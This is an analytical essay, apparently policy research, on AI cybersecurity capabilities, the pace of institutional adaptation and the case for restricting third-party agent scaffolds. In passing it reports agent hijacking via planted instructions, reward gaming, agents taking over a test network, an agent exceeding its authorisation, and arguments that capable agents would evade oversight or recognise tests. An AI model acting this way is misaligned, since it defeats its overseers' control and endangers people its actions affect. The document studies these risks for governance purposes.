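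VulnCheck's criticism of the quality of the reports has more support. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reports that the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, decided that 19 of 34 reports did not describe vulnerabilities. Of the rest, they rated six as low severity and had yet to assess nine. Anthropic says 94.2% of reviewed findings were real, but that figure comes from the outside firms and includes flaws that maintainers decline to fix. Both figures can be right, since the curl reports came through a newer service that skips the outside review. That service leaves the checking to maintainers, which gives them more work.

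Much less is public about Glasswing members' own software. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in a single version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, points out that outsiders cannot see the fixes that companies like Microsoft and Cisco quietly make to their own products. The open-source figures may therefore understate the programme's achievements. The security expert Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, complained that Anthropic withheld details and expected people to trust it. Anthropic has a good reason to withhold details of flaws that attackers could still use, but this also prevents outsiders from checking its claim that its partners found 10,000 serious flaws.

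Anthropic acknowledges that its count of patches does not show how many people have installed them, and VulnCheck's count does not either. VulnCheck found that hackers had exploited two of the 442 publicly catalogued flaws credited to Anthropic. This is encouraging, but it covers only attacks that someone noticed, and most of the flaws Anthropic's models have found are not yet public.

### How quickly institutions respond

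The software industry responded to Mythos Preview within weeks, although the public could not use it. Infosecurity Magazine's *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era* lists five large projects and coalitions set up between May and July to help open-source maintainers. By Red Hat's count, one of the five, IBM and Red Hat's Lightwell, had fixed over 400 flaws in Java software since June (Infosecurity Magazine, *Red Hat's Lightwell Project Remediates 400 Open-Source Vulnerabilities*). In July the US government launched Gold Eagle, a programme for collecting reports of flaws and coordinating patches.

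This is some evidence against the view that institutions adapt only to models they can try. However, these institutions were reacting to a rise in security reports as well as to an announcement. Messages to the security inbox of OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the internet's traffic, rose from about nine a month to about 70. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, said in May that its private security mailing list had become "almost entirely unmanageable" because researchers using the same AI tools kept reporting the same flaws. Public models had also added to the volume of reports. In January curl's founder stopped paying rewards for bug reports because so many were worthless and written by AI.

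Businesses have also used public models for defence. Anthropic said in May that customers of its code-scanning product had patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks with Claude Opus 4.7, a public model. Its open-source work with Mythos Preview had led to 97 patches by then. The difference seems to be only weak evidence for public access, because Anthropic attributes much of it to businesses fixing their own code, while open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers. Anthropic also did not say how serious the 2,100 flaws were. *Beware delaying public deployment* argues that society adapts better to public models than to withheld ones, but does not measure this. A fair test would be to give similar organisations the same model at different times, then count how many fixes each had installed.

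Laws have taken far longer to adapt. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The EU's duties for makers of general-purpose models began in August 2025, nearly three years later, even though the EU had proposed its AI Act before ChatGPT existed. California's law took effect just over three years after ChatGPT's release, and New York's will take effect just over four years after it. A head start of a few months is too short for writing a new law, but it may be enough for regulators to apply an existing one.

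Schools can react quickly when the response is simple. New York City's public schools blocked ChatGPT on their networks in January 2023, within six weeks of its release, and dropped the ban that May. Neither decision shows that teachers had changed how they set or marked homework, the adaptation that advocates of early release hope for.

### What would count as failure

The clearest failure to adapt would be a serious attack through a flaw that defenders had found during the head start but not fixed. A growing backlog of unfixed flaws is a weaker warning, because maintainers may be fixing the most dangerous ones first. A successful break-in is not always a failure to adapt either, because the victim may recover quickly, as when a hospital restores its records from a backup within an hour. Repeated attacks of the same kind, with victims recovering no faster, would be much stronger evidence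 that society was not adapting.

Defenders who adapt to one model may also be overtaken by the next. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a test in which AISI built a well-protected imitation of a company network, with no deliberately planted route for an attacker. GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every run to take control of the network. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every run they completed, and GPT-6.2 typically needed about 15 hours and $168. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra ten weeks after the first customers got Sol.

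AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and the network had no security staff watching for intruders. A mistake in the setup also gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre said the test does not prove AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation, but urged organisations to reconsider their risks. The backlog from Mythos Preview matters more if models this much stronger arrive before maintainers clear it.

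The same test may give a different answer in biology. If it took a year to develop a treatment for a new pathogen and distribute it widely, which is an assumed and fairly optimistic figure, a lag of four to seven months would be far too short. The lag may also be different in biology, since AISI measured it only for hacking and warned against applying it to other capabilities.

However, much of the defence against a pandemic does not require a frontier model or knowledge of the particular pathogen. Toner's examples include screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment, monitoring for outbreaks and developing drugs that work against many viruses. Governments can begin all of this as soon as they foresee the danger. Toner thought they already had enough warning about models that could help novices make known pathogens.

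*Beware delaying public deployment* suggests that attackers probably have a greater advantage over defenders in biology than in cybersecurity, but that providers can refuse dangerous biology requests with less harm to defenders. Someone protecting a network often needs the same exploit as someone attacking it, while a hospital preparing for a pandemic rarely needs instructions for making a virus. A provider could therefore restrict its most dangerous biological capabilities for years with relatively little downside. If its safeguards hold, society has until the arrival of an open-weight model with the same capabilities to build up stockpiles and screening.

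## The case for restricting third-party agents

Rules about who may use a model do not determine what those users may build with it. An approved customer can still put the model in a scaffold that the model's provider has never seen and leave it running overnight. Advocates of restriction think that a model in a scaffold can be more dangerous than the model alone, and that the resulting agent often affects other people before anyone has tested it.

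### Abilities that nobody tested

A provider tests its model before release, but outsiders keep writing new scaffolds for it afterwards. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, points out that the capabilities and risks of AI systems increasingly come from scaffolding and the computing power used to run them, as well as from the models. A released model can therefore become more dangerous even if its provider doesn't change it.

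A scaffold can raise a model's success rate just by having it try again. Suppose a model writes a working exploit in 10% of its attempts, and a program can check whether an exploit works. A scaffold that allows up to 20 independent attempts will succeed about 88% of the time (1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88). Testing the model with a single attempt would therefore badly underestimate the agent.

The provider can run the same test with retries, tools and memory, so the premise holds only to the extent that outsiders find better scaffolds than the provider's testers did. The testers know the model well and may have trained it to work in a particular scaffold, but there are far more outsiders and they have much longer to experiment.

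### Taking the person out of the loop

*Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (Chan, Salganik and colleagues, 2023) lists four characteristics that make a system more agentic, especially in combination. The system can reach a goal without being told how, it affects the world with no person in between, it acts as if pursuing a measurable objective, and it makes decisions that depend on one another over a long period. Even a factory robot that runs unattended for days has no agency in this sense, because its actions affect only the product it is making.

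A system that learned to maximise its score in the boat-racing game CoastRunners left the course and turned in circles, which earned it a high score without finishing the race. Anyone watching would have seen the problem at once, but an agent that found a similar shortcut while managing a company's accounts could do serious damage before anyone checked its work.

An autonomous agent also takes the place of a person who might have refused to act. *Through the Chat Window and Into the Real World*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, contrasts a chatbot that advises a human hacker with an agent that carries out the intrusion itself. The hacker has to act on each piece of the chatbot's advice, and may lose their nerve or make a mistake.

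An agent that is nearly always right can still be unsafe to leave unsupervised, because small error rates add up over a long task. Suppose, for illustration, that each step independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being harmful and a task takes 200 steps. About 18% of tasks will then include at least one harmful step. If a person reviews every step and catches nine out of ten harmful ones, the figure falls to about 2%.

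A reviewer may catch far fewer than nine in ten. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) warns that steps which each seem safe can combine in harmful ways. It also describes a false alarm in 1980, when computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America, and people discovered the error by comparing separate warning systems. Someone who clicks "approve" on an agent's next command often has no independent source to check and knows only what the agent has reported.

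### Speed, copies and bystanders

If 1,000 people each ran the agent in that calculation once a day without review, about 180 tasks a day would include a harmful step. The copies would also have the same weaknesses. Mitchell and colleagues describe "hijacking", in which an outsider gives an agent malicious instructions, for example to send out its user's confidential information. An attacker who finds a way to hijack one copy can probably use it on the others, and may hijack many of them before the builder learns of the first attack.

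Some harms build up slowly. Chan and colleagues cite evidence that a single rent-setting algorithm may have contributed significantly to higher rents across the United States. No individual rent decision would have looked disastrous, and tenants had no say in whether landlords used the software.

An agent's operator keeps the benefits while bystanders bear some of the harm, so the operator has too little reason to be careful. Competition makes this worse. Chan and colleagues expect companies to favour more agentic systems because these systems need less human labour and can find solutions that people would miss. Even a cautious builder may remove an approval step if its competitors have done so.

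### Who is responsible

OpenAI's *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* observes that someone could often have prevented a harm at many stages. With a third-party agent, different parties usually control those stages. When an agent deletes a customer database, the provider could have trained the model to avoid destructive commands, the builder could have made the scaffold ask for confirmation, and the operator could have withheld the password, so each has some grounds for blaming the other two.

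Chan and colleagues insist that calling a system agentic does not shift responsibility from people to the machine. They compare the people behind it to an employer, who can be liable for carelessly hiring someone who then causes harm. On this view, somebody is always responsible, and the practical problem is to establish who that is before the agent runs. Courts already divide liability among several companies when a product fails, so this premise is a stronger argument for giving each party clear duties than for a ban.

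### What the academic proposals would restrict

Chan and colleagues suggest that society could agree on a threshold of agency and bar systems above it from consequential sectors such as energy, the military, finance, health care and criminal justice. They also discuss limits on computing power, which would slow the development of more agentic systems, and an existing proposal for an "FDA for algorithms", which would examine each system before deployment as the US drug regulator does with medicines. They offer these as preliminary directions and do not say where the threshold should be.

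Mitchell and colleagues, all at Hugging Face, argue that nobody should develop fully autonomous agents, which they define as agents that can write and run new code "beyond predefined constraints". Such agents are at the highest of the five levels on their scale, which starts with a program that only displays a model's output. They prefer semi-autonomous agents, over which people keep some control.

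This line is hard to apply to coding agents, which are built to write and run code. An agent confined to a sealed-off part of a computer presumably stays within predefined constraints, but only if it cannot get out. The definition also differs from that of Feng and colleagues, who measure autonomy by the user's role. If an agent writes its own code but needs the user's approval to run it, they would not place it at their highest level.

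*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* draws its evidence from a review of research, product marketing and news reports, and does not measure harm itself. Mitchell and colleagues conclude that risks to safety, security and privacy rise with autonomy, while efficiency and assistance can improve or get worse. They report finding "no clear benefit" of fully autonomous agents. This is hard to reconcile with their finding that each higher level of autonomy offers more assistance with less guidance, though they may mean that full autonomy adds nothing that a semi-autonomous agent could not provide.

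A third proposal, *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, 2024), concerns much more capable systems. It focuses on "long-term planning agents", which choose plans by how well they expect each to serve a goal over a long period. The paper's main example is an agent that uses reinforcement learning to maximise a reward. If people can withhold the reward, a sufficiently capable agent has a strong incentive to stop them from interfering.

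Testing would probably not reveal whether an agent would try to escape. A tester who gives the agent a real chance to escape risks letting it succeed, and a fake chance works only if the agent doesn't recognise the test. Michael Cohen told the Center for AI Policy Podcast in 2024 that years of successful tests on less capable agents would therefore not show how an agent that can recognise a test would behave. The proposal is to bar developers from building sufficiently capable long-term planning agents, and for governments to strictly control the resources needed to build them.

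Cohen accepts that the rule would stop some harmless systems, and he would relax it once researchers could tell which agents were safe. To block fewer harmless systems in the meantime, he would exempt those trained with too little computing power to pose the risk, a measure he calls crude. He regarded the language models of 2024 as weak reinforcement learners whose strength came from imitating human text. That assessment is less reassuring now that providers rely heavily on reinforcement learning to train models as agents.

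None of these proposals singles out third parties. Chan and colleagues are concerned with highly agentic systems, whoever makes them. Cohen's limit on computing power would apply to a company that trains a powerful agent but would miss someone who writes a scaffold on a laptop and pays to use an existing model. Anyone who cites these works to support restricting only third parties needs a further reason to treat them differently.

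### Withholding scaffolds at launch

Staged release provides one such reason. In the online post *Staged release*, Zach Stein-Perlman tentatively suggests that AI companies first release a frontier model without fine-tuning or "powerful scaffolding", and use this period to find and fix problems. Alternatively, a company could give fuller access only to trusted users, or to few enough untrusted users that it can watch them closely. The proposal responds to the worry about untested abilities, because the provider can study how the model behaves in strong scaffolds before outsiders can use it that way.

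Stein-Perlman had doubts about how much staged release would help. Few releases at the time advanced the frontier substantially, and he thought a company that tested thoroughly, left a margin for error and monitored use would hardly need it. He expected it to matter more once fairly small advances could enable catastrophic misuse. OpenAI has since rated GPT-6 Astra as Critical for cybersecurity, which strengthens the case for his proposal.

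Commenters on the post mostly discuss feasibility. One points out that users normally decide whether to build a scaffold, and is unsure how to define a powerful one. One reply is that a provider may have a private scaffold that suits its model better than any other, and could withhold it at first. This would not restrict the scaffolds that outsiders write. Another commenter makes a more useful proposal: offer the model only through the provider's own interface, or through an API with rate limits, monitoring and suitable terms. With an interface-only launch, the provider does not have to define a scaffold, because it has not yet given outside software a way to call the model.

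OpenAI has launched several models in roughly this way. It released GPT-5.2-Codex to paying ChatGPT users through its own coding agent, Codex, and planned to add API access in the following weeks. In February 2026 it held back full API access to GPT-5.3-Codex, which would have let customers automate their use of the model at scale, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's new model leaps ahead in coding capabilities*. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* said that API deployments "require different safeguards", and the company launched that model in ChatGPT and Codex first. API customers had it by 24 April, the same month.

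A delay is the mildest restriction on agents, because it only makes builders wait. But a few weeks may be too short to learn much about how outsiders would use the model. The delay also doesn't cover every agent, since Codex, itself an agent, had the new model from the first day.

### Stricter limits

A provider could go further and let only vetted builders run agents on its models. It could then inspect each scaffold and would know whom to contact when something went wrong, which would help with both untested abilities and scattered responsibility. Vetting would mainly burden small builders. The game designer who wrote Auto-GPT might well have failed a check intended for companies. Honest builders may also have to apply to keep working normally. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* warns that the company's automated systems can mistake ordinary development for risky security work and send the requests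 to an older model, GPT-5.2. Developers can avoid this by joining OpenAI's vetted programme.

Barring agents from certain domains, as Chan and colleagues suggest, protects bystanders where mistakes do the most harm. However, a ban in health care would stop agents from booking appointments as well as choosing treatments, unless someone wrote and enforced detailed exceptions. The Carnegie Endowment argues that regulating uses can be at least as burdensome as regulating models, because compliance costs deter customers from adopting the models.

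If the main worry is that agents act without a person checking them, requiring human approval is the obvious remedy, but users would probably stop reading the requests long before the end of a long task. If a coding agent made 300 tool calls for one request, approving them at ten seconds each would take 50 minutes. Requiring approval only for irreversible steps, such as sending money or deleting files, would take much less time. However, the builder would have to identify those steps in advance, and the rule would miss harm from a series of individually harmless steps.

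A cap on autonomy would limit the agent's design instead of its individual steps, for example by restricting how long it may run or how many copies it may start. *Position: AI agents should be regulated based on autonomous action sequences* (2025) proposes similar regulation. Feng and colleagues suggest "autonomy certificates", which an outside body would issue to inform other developers and agents how independently a particular agent behaves. They do not propose a legal maximum, but a regulator could use such certificates to enforce one. A cap would address both the absence of a person and the number of copies. It would also rule out much of what people want agents for, such as working through a long list of software bugs overnight.

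A general ban on third-party agents would need the strongest justification, because it would stop harmless agents along with dangerous ones. Even Cohen and colleagues' argument would not support one, since it concerns only agents capable enough to escape control. The ban would end products like HubSpot's Breeze and leave customers with only the agents that model providers chose to sell. Outside researchers would also lose a way to study how agents fail. *Model access for third parties* (2026) already objects that outsiders work under refusals and other policies that don't apply to the companies' own staff, and cannot always fine-tune a model for their own field.

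### Limits on weak agents

The most alarming premises apply only to capable agents. In 2023 Auto-GPT repeated itself and achieved almost nothing, so the fact that a far better planner could escape human control was no reason to restrict it. Feng and colleagues add that a fairly incapable agent can safely have a lot of autonomy if its task is simple and well defined. Cohen's argument about testing also favours weak agents, because if an agent cannot recognise a test, the results are informative and regulators can judge it individually.

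Advocates of restriction can reply that a weak, harmless agent may quickly become capable, because its builder can connect the same scaffold to a stronger model, perhaps by changing one line of code. This is a good reason to tie rules to the model an agent uses and to review the agent again when the model changes. It does not justify restricting the agent while it still runs on the weaker model.

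Supporters of restrictions can also point out that weak agents cause other kinds of harm. A simple program can send a million unwanted messages, and an easily confused agent may be easier to hijack. These harms can justify limits on volume and on access to sensitive accounts, whatever the agent's capability.

Supporters of restrictions also argue for acting early. Chan and colleagues want people to anticipate harms because there are strong economic and military incentives to deploy more agentic systems, and companies will find it harder to give up agents once they depend on them. But restricting weak agents would prevent people from learning from failures that do little damage. A government could avoid this by passing a rule early but having it take effect only when models reach a specified level of capability.

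### Providers' own agents

A provider's own agent runs the same loop on the same model as a third-party agent, so most of these premises apply equally to it. Providers' agents also act quickly, run in many copies and affect people who never agreed to it. OpenAI itself was testing the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026.

The usual argument for restricting third-party agents is that a provider knows more about its own. It can test the model and scaffold together before release and change either one when something goes wrong. One company is also responsible for both, so there are fewer parties to dispute who is at fault. In its safety documentation for GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI describes safeguards built into Codex and tells users to restrict the agent's internet access to trusted sites. A third-party scaffold may lack equivalent safeguards.

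OpenAI also trained GPT-5.3-Codex to avoid actions that destroy data, and outside builders who use the model benefit from that training. They can add their own limits on internet access, and a provider could require them to do so by contract. The provider's advantage is therefore a reason to demand equivalent safeguards from outside builders, but not to exclude those who have them.

A provider also has a commercial interest in favoring its own agents over third-party ones. While it holds back API access, competing coding agents must use an older model. Chan and colleagues worry that increasingly agentic systems could concentrate power in the few companies able to build them, and a rule that bound only outsiders would add to that concentration. Applying the same limits to every agent of similar capability would avoid this. The provider's better knowledge of its own agents would still justify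 a short delay for outsiders at launch, as long as the provider used the time to test the kinds of scaffold outsiders are likely to build.

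## The case for leaving third-party agents open

Some defenders of third-party agents argue that restricting agents now would make later ones more dangerous, or would deprive society of what outside builders discover. These arguments, if correct, count against restrictions no matter who imposes them. Other defenders mainly object to letting providers choose the restrictions, because providers sell agents of their own. These defenders could accept a limit that a regulator wrote and that also applied to the providers. Few in either group claim that third-party agents are harmless.

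### Readable steps and the scaffold overhang

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who founded the Alignment Research Center, argued in 2023 that agents built from language models are an unusually safe route to powerful AI. He was explaining why the centre's evaluation team should publish more about what such agents can do. He hesitated to recommend deliberately speeding up their development, but his reasons also count against holding scaffolds back.

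An agent can become more capable through a stronger model or a better scaffold, and Christiano preferred the better scaffold. Suppose an AI is checking a company's accounts for fraud. A very capable model might read the ledger and simply name a guilty employee. A weaker model in a good scaffold might list unusual payments in one call, look up the recipients in the next and compare the results in a third. A person could read what passes between the calls and step in if something looked wrong.

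Christiano saw two further advantages. Such an agent would choose steps that a person who understood the goal would approve of, so nobody would have to reduce the goal to a score, which an agent might learn to raise without achieving the goal. The agent would also reach a given level of ability with a weaker model, and he thought weaker models were less likely to hide their real aims during training. The philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini made a similar case in *Language agents reduce the risk of existential catastrophe* and called for more support for developing these agents.

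Christiano also worried about an overhang. In 2023 companies were investing billions of dollars in larger models. If they spent only millions on agents, and agents turned out to matter, a small further investment could suddenly make existing models much more capable. Building agents early would make the easy improvements while models were still weak.

Christiano guessed that speeding up AI by one day through better agents would slow later progress by half a day, though he was sympathetic to estimates from 0 to 0.9 days. He also guessed that an extra day to prepare is worth about twice as much once AI systems are very powerful. If both guesses are right, building agents early loses one day now and gains the equivalent of 0.5 × 2 = 1 day later, so the two cancel out. At 0.9 days, the gain would be 1.8 days. Timing alone left him ambivalent, so his case depended heavily on agents being readable.

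Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, doubted in the comments that agents would stay readable. He pointed out that splitting a task into parts rarely helped the models of the time. He expected companies to train models on complicated tasks from start to finish, which would move the planning inside the model and make agents very hard to audit. Christiano thought such training would make at most a marginal difference.

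Habryka was largely right about the training. *Beyond Pipelines* (Sang, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) describes a shift from "pipeline" agents, in which hand-written code constrains how the model chooses what to do, to "model-native" agents, in which the model's own way of choosing is the whole agent. The paper traces the change to reinforcement learning, which built planning into OpenAI's o1 model and tool use into its successor, o3. For example, Google's first Deep Research agent followed an engineered sequence of searches, while OpenAI trained a version of o3 to work out the research strategy itself.

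An industry has grown up around this training. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel describes companies that build practice environments where models learn to use a web browser or write financial models in Excel. The change dismayed some people who had shared Christiano's hopes. *AGI with RL is Bad News for Safety*, a forum post from December 2024, calls it "a concerning development" because its author had wanted companies to stick to models that learn by predicting text.

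Christiano foresaw that models would benefit more and more from reasoning in writing and using tools. But if Pachocki is right that written reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide to what models do, much of its safety advantage is gone. An agent's actions are still readable, since whoever runs the scaffold can record every command and web request. That is a good reason to require logs from third-party agents, though this would be a mild restriction.

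The evaluation team Christiano was advising later became METR, an independent organisation that measures what agents can do. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) also offers some evidence on the overhang. It compares Anthropic's and OpenAI's coding agents with two of METR's own general scaffolds, one of them a simple loop in which the model acts and looks at the result. METR measured how long a task each combination of model and scaffold could handle, based on the time the task takes a human. Claude Opus 4.5 did better in Claude Code than in the simple loop in 50.7% of resamples of the results. GPT-5 did better in Codex than in METR's more complex scaffold in only 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant.

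People usually check in on Claude Code and Codex while the agents work, but METR's tasks had no user to consult, so the comparison may understate what the two products can do. Still, if years of commercial work on scaffolds had uncovered a lot of hidden ability, it should have appeared in the results.

The evidence is less clear for open-ended work. *Beyond the Model* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared a minimal scaffold with an elaborate one, using ten open-weight models. It also examined a public leaderboard for repairing software bugs, on which a more advanced scaffold, OpenHands, added 13.6 percentage points to Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score but only 5.5 to a stronger model's. On bigger jobs, such as generating a whole code repository, the elaborate scaffold tended to help strong models more, because weak ones could not handle the extra complexity. A scaffold that adds little today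 might therefore add more when someone connects it to the next model.

A restriction on third parties alone would do little to create an overhang, because OpenAI and Anthropic would keep improving and selling their own scaffolds. Christiano's argument is mainly a reason not to stop work on scaffolds altogether. Because so much of an agent's skill now comes from training, a sudden jump in capability is more likely to come from a model that its provider has trained but not released.

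### Failing early and in public

Mowshowitz would have preferred that nobody turn language models into agents, but in 2023 he saw that people would do it anyway. He therefore wanted them to start with GPT-4, while agents were harmless, so that society would meet more capable agents gradually. Otherwise there would be an "agent overhang", and the first working agents might run on a far more dangerous model. He hoped that early failures would act as "fire alarms" and give people chances to correct their mistakes.

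Someone gave Auto-GPT the goal of destroying humanity, named it ChaosGPT and let others watch it plan. It made no progress toward that goal. The alignment researcher Seth Herd wrote in *Agentized LLMs will change the alignment landscape* (2023) that ChaosGPT gave him his first visceral fear of AI destroying humanity. He expected public opinion to shift as more people watched agents think, and he saw an advantage in agents that reason about their goals in English.

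Agents that depend on a hosted model are also easier to stop. If an Auto-GPT agent had somehow broken into a computer cluster, OpenAI could have stopped it by closing the account it used.

Herd did not conclude that agents should be left alone. He thought that anyone would soon be able to start one, that attack is easier than defence, and that the world would eventually need very strong monitoring, including breaking all encryption. In a later review of the post, he said progress had been a bit slower than he expected, partly because agents struggled to read web pages and models needed special training to reason well step by step. Agents therefore stayed weak for longer than he had predicted, which gave people more time to learn from them.

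It is hard to show that they used it. Auto-GPT mostly failed by getting stuck in loops or leaving tasks unfinished, which gave builders something to fix but governments little reason to act. More serious failures seem to have influenced at least one provider. Within about two months of the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, Pachocki was calling for mandatory safety standards and OpenAI had held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it failed to stay within its authorisation. OpenAI may have had other reasons for both, and the agents in the break-in were OpenAI's own, so the alarm did not depend on third-party access.

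Governments have done less in response to the break-in. The state and EU laws and the June order against Fable 5 came before it, and the September accord with the White House is voluntary.

Mowshowitz had predicted that outside evaluators would one day find abilities that everyone had agreed should prevent a release, and that the company would then announce safeguards, change the standard and release the model anyway. GPT-6 Astra fits the part about safeguards, although OpenAI's rules already allowed the release of a model rated Critical. Anthropic came closer to changing the standard when it dropped its pledge to pause. The withholding of GPT-6.1 Astra goes against the prediction.

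Failures can also reassure people. ChaosGPT frightened Herd, but others who watched it flounder became less worried. To counter this, Mowshowitz proposed that people say in advance what would alarm them, because otherwise it is easy to explain each failure away. One candidate was an agent that could make a profit on its own, a test proposed by Amjad Masad, who runs the coding company Replit.

The argument is also much weaker now that agents are capable. An agent that can take over a well-protected test network may do lasting damage the first time it fails, and closing an account cannot stop an agent that runs on downloaded weights. There is still a fairly good case for letting weak agents run and making operators report serious failures, but it does not support giving strong agents the same freedom.

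### Competition and bargaining power

A provider that sells its own agents gains customers when it refuses or delays access for competing agents, whether or not the restriction makes anyone safer. Disputes over access for OpenClaw and Cursor, a coding tool, have made this a practical concern.

Independent scaffolds also give customers bargaining power. A business whose agent works with several companies' models can respond to a price rise by switching models and keeping the rest of its system. The new model may need some testing and adjustment, but the threat to leave is credible. A business that depends on one company for both its model and its agent would have much more to replace.

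Customers might accept this if a provider's own scaffold always worked best with its model. *Finding the Right Fit* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested that with four configurable scaffolds and five models, along with Codex running GPT-6 Astra and Claude Code running Claude Opus 5. The tests covered 120 general computer tasks, 99 professional ones and 63 hard command-line ones. The table gives average scores out of 100.

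| Tasks | Claude in Claude Code | Claude in the best alternative | GPT in Codex | GPT in the best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General (TUA-Bench) | 68.9 | 65.4 (openJiuwen) | 63.7 | 66.4 (openJiuwen) |
| Professional (ALE-CLI) | 54.3 | 53.1 (OpenHands) | 56.3 | 58.5 (PI) |
| Command line (Terminal-Bench 4) | 49.2 | 57.1 (OpenHands) | 55.6 | 60.3 (PI) |

This comparison favours the alternatives, because the best of four scaffolds will often beat a fifth by luck. The gap between Codex and PI on the command-line tasks was three tasks out of 63. But Codex came fourth, third and second out of five on the three sets, so it was not clearly superior. A customer restricted to Codex and Claude Code would have lost a little in most cases and gained a little in others.

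Other evidence favours providers' own agents. *Harness-Bench* (2026) cites a study that found that proprietary models perform best in their developers' own agent systems. According to *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, GPT-5 scored 49.6% on an earlier version of the command-line test with Codex and 33.9% with Mini-SWE-Agent. But Mini-SWE-Agent is deliberately minimal, so this result is weak evidence of how Codex compares with a serious competitor.

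Choice may matter more for cost. On the command-line tasks, Li and colleagues paid $4.66 per task to run GPT-6 Astra in PI and $19.94 in DeepSeek's scaffold, which also scored about eight points lower. A provider that charges by the amount of text processed earns more from the wasteful scaffold. An independent builder competing on price has a reason to cut that waste, as does a provider that sells its agent for a fixed monthly fee.

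A provider can also use safety to justify a restriction that happens to protect its business. Andrew Ng, for example, complained that Anthropic cited safety as its reason for making Fable 5 less useful to potential competitors. According to Ng, Anthropic did this secretly at first, then told users after a backlash but kept the restriction.

A restriction may be necessary even if the provider has a commercial motive for it. The provider may be the only party that can quickly stop an agent from sending spam or attacking a website, and it pays for the computing that a badly designed scaffold wastes. Competition also creates dangers because it tempts builders to remove approval steps. Several large providers compete, so a builder that one rejects may find another.

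These replies justify some restrictions, but they don't justify letting a provider set them as it likes. A provider could publish its criteria, give builders notice and reasons, let them appeal to someone outside the company, and hold its own agents to the same rules. That would address most of the objection to providers' power. A regulator's rule could meet the same conditions, though even a neutral rule tends to favour large companies, because a fixed compliance cost burdens a builder with three employees more than it burdens OpenAI.

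### What outside builders find

Auto-GPT is the obvious example of a use that came from outside OpenAI. Within weeks of GPT-4's release, a game designer had shown the public what the model could and could not do when run in a loop. Christiano thought this kind of knowledge was very valuable because a broad understanding of what AI can do would make companies more careful and governments quicker to respond. He argued that people who do not work with models have the most to learn. He guessed roughly that sharing such information does five to ten times as much good as it does harm by speeding up AI.

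Outsiders also find faults in open agents. Li and colleagues examined how agents failed and found that models could usually repair an error if the scaffold reported it clearly. OpenHands stops an agent that keeps repeating the same failed action. This ended 55 runs, 48 of them with Kimi K3, which kept trying to edit a file without supplying the new text. PI sets no time limit on commands by default, and 34 runs hung on a final command that never finished. Many other agents failed at the end, when they took their own check as proof that the work was done. Li and colleagues published the records of all 6,204 runs they scored, so other builders can look for further faults.

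METR noticed odd behaviour in the providers' own products. GPT-5 in Codex often ended its work by offering more help to a user who did not exist. In one task with a limited number of queries, Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code repeatedly used up most of them with an automatic script that did not print the answers. Anthropic and OpenAI may well have known about such habits, but their customers could not have relied on the companies to tell them.

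The evidence that outsiders find defences is thinner. A scaffold is a natural place for defences because it can limit an agent's permissions and record its actions. Hu and colleagues list permissions and logging among the parts of a modern scaffold, but they studied only the parts that affect performance most directly. Li and colleagues' scores also measure task completion. An agent that completed a task recklessly could score as well as a careful one, so neither set of results shows that outside scaffolds are safer.

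Advocates of restriction can reply that most of this came from researchers, whom a provider could admit through vetted access. That would preserve much of the work on faults. It would do less to preserve the discovery of new uses, because nobody knows in advance which hobbyist will have the next good idea, and the purposes applicants state are a poor guide.

A harder objection to answer is that outsiders' skill adds to the worry about dangerous abilities the provider never tested. Li and colleagues' results give a rough idea of how much a provider might miss on ordinary tasks. On the command-line set, testing GPT-6 Astra only in Codex would have understated its best score by 4.8 points, and testing Claude Opus 5 only in Claude Code by 7.9. An average can hide a larger change in one dangerous skill, and none of these tasks measured harm. But a provider could reduce the problem by running its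 safety tests in several popular outside scaffolds before launch, and it can only do that if outsiders are free to build them.

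## How much risk third-party agents have added so far

A third-party agent adds risk only if it leads to harm that the alternatives would not have caused. Most people who can call a model through an API can also use it in a chat window or in the provider's own agent, so the fair comparison is usually with a product like Claude Code or Codex, not with a model without tools.

A third-party scaffold could make a model more capable than the provider's own agent does. It could also give more people the same capability, with weaker security and fewer checks. Researchers have measured the effect on capability many times, but rarely on dangerous tasks. The evidence on security and checks comes mostly from incidents.

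### How much a scaffold adds to capability

The most striking recent gap between harnesses is on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games whose rules the player has to work out. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in September 2026 the model's best score was 62.7% in the foundation's Standard harness and 99.9% in its Provider Adapter harness. Those two scores came from different settings for how much the model reasons. With the same setting in both harnesses, the gap ranged from 36 to about 80 percentage points.

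The Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compresses long conversations. OpenAI designed both features and uses them in ChatGPT and Codex. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports a similar effect found earlier with an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. It scored 13.3% on the public games when the harness discarded its reasoning after every move, and 38.3% with both features on.

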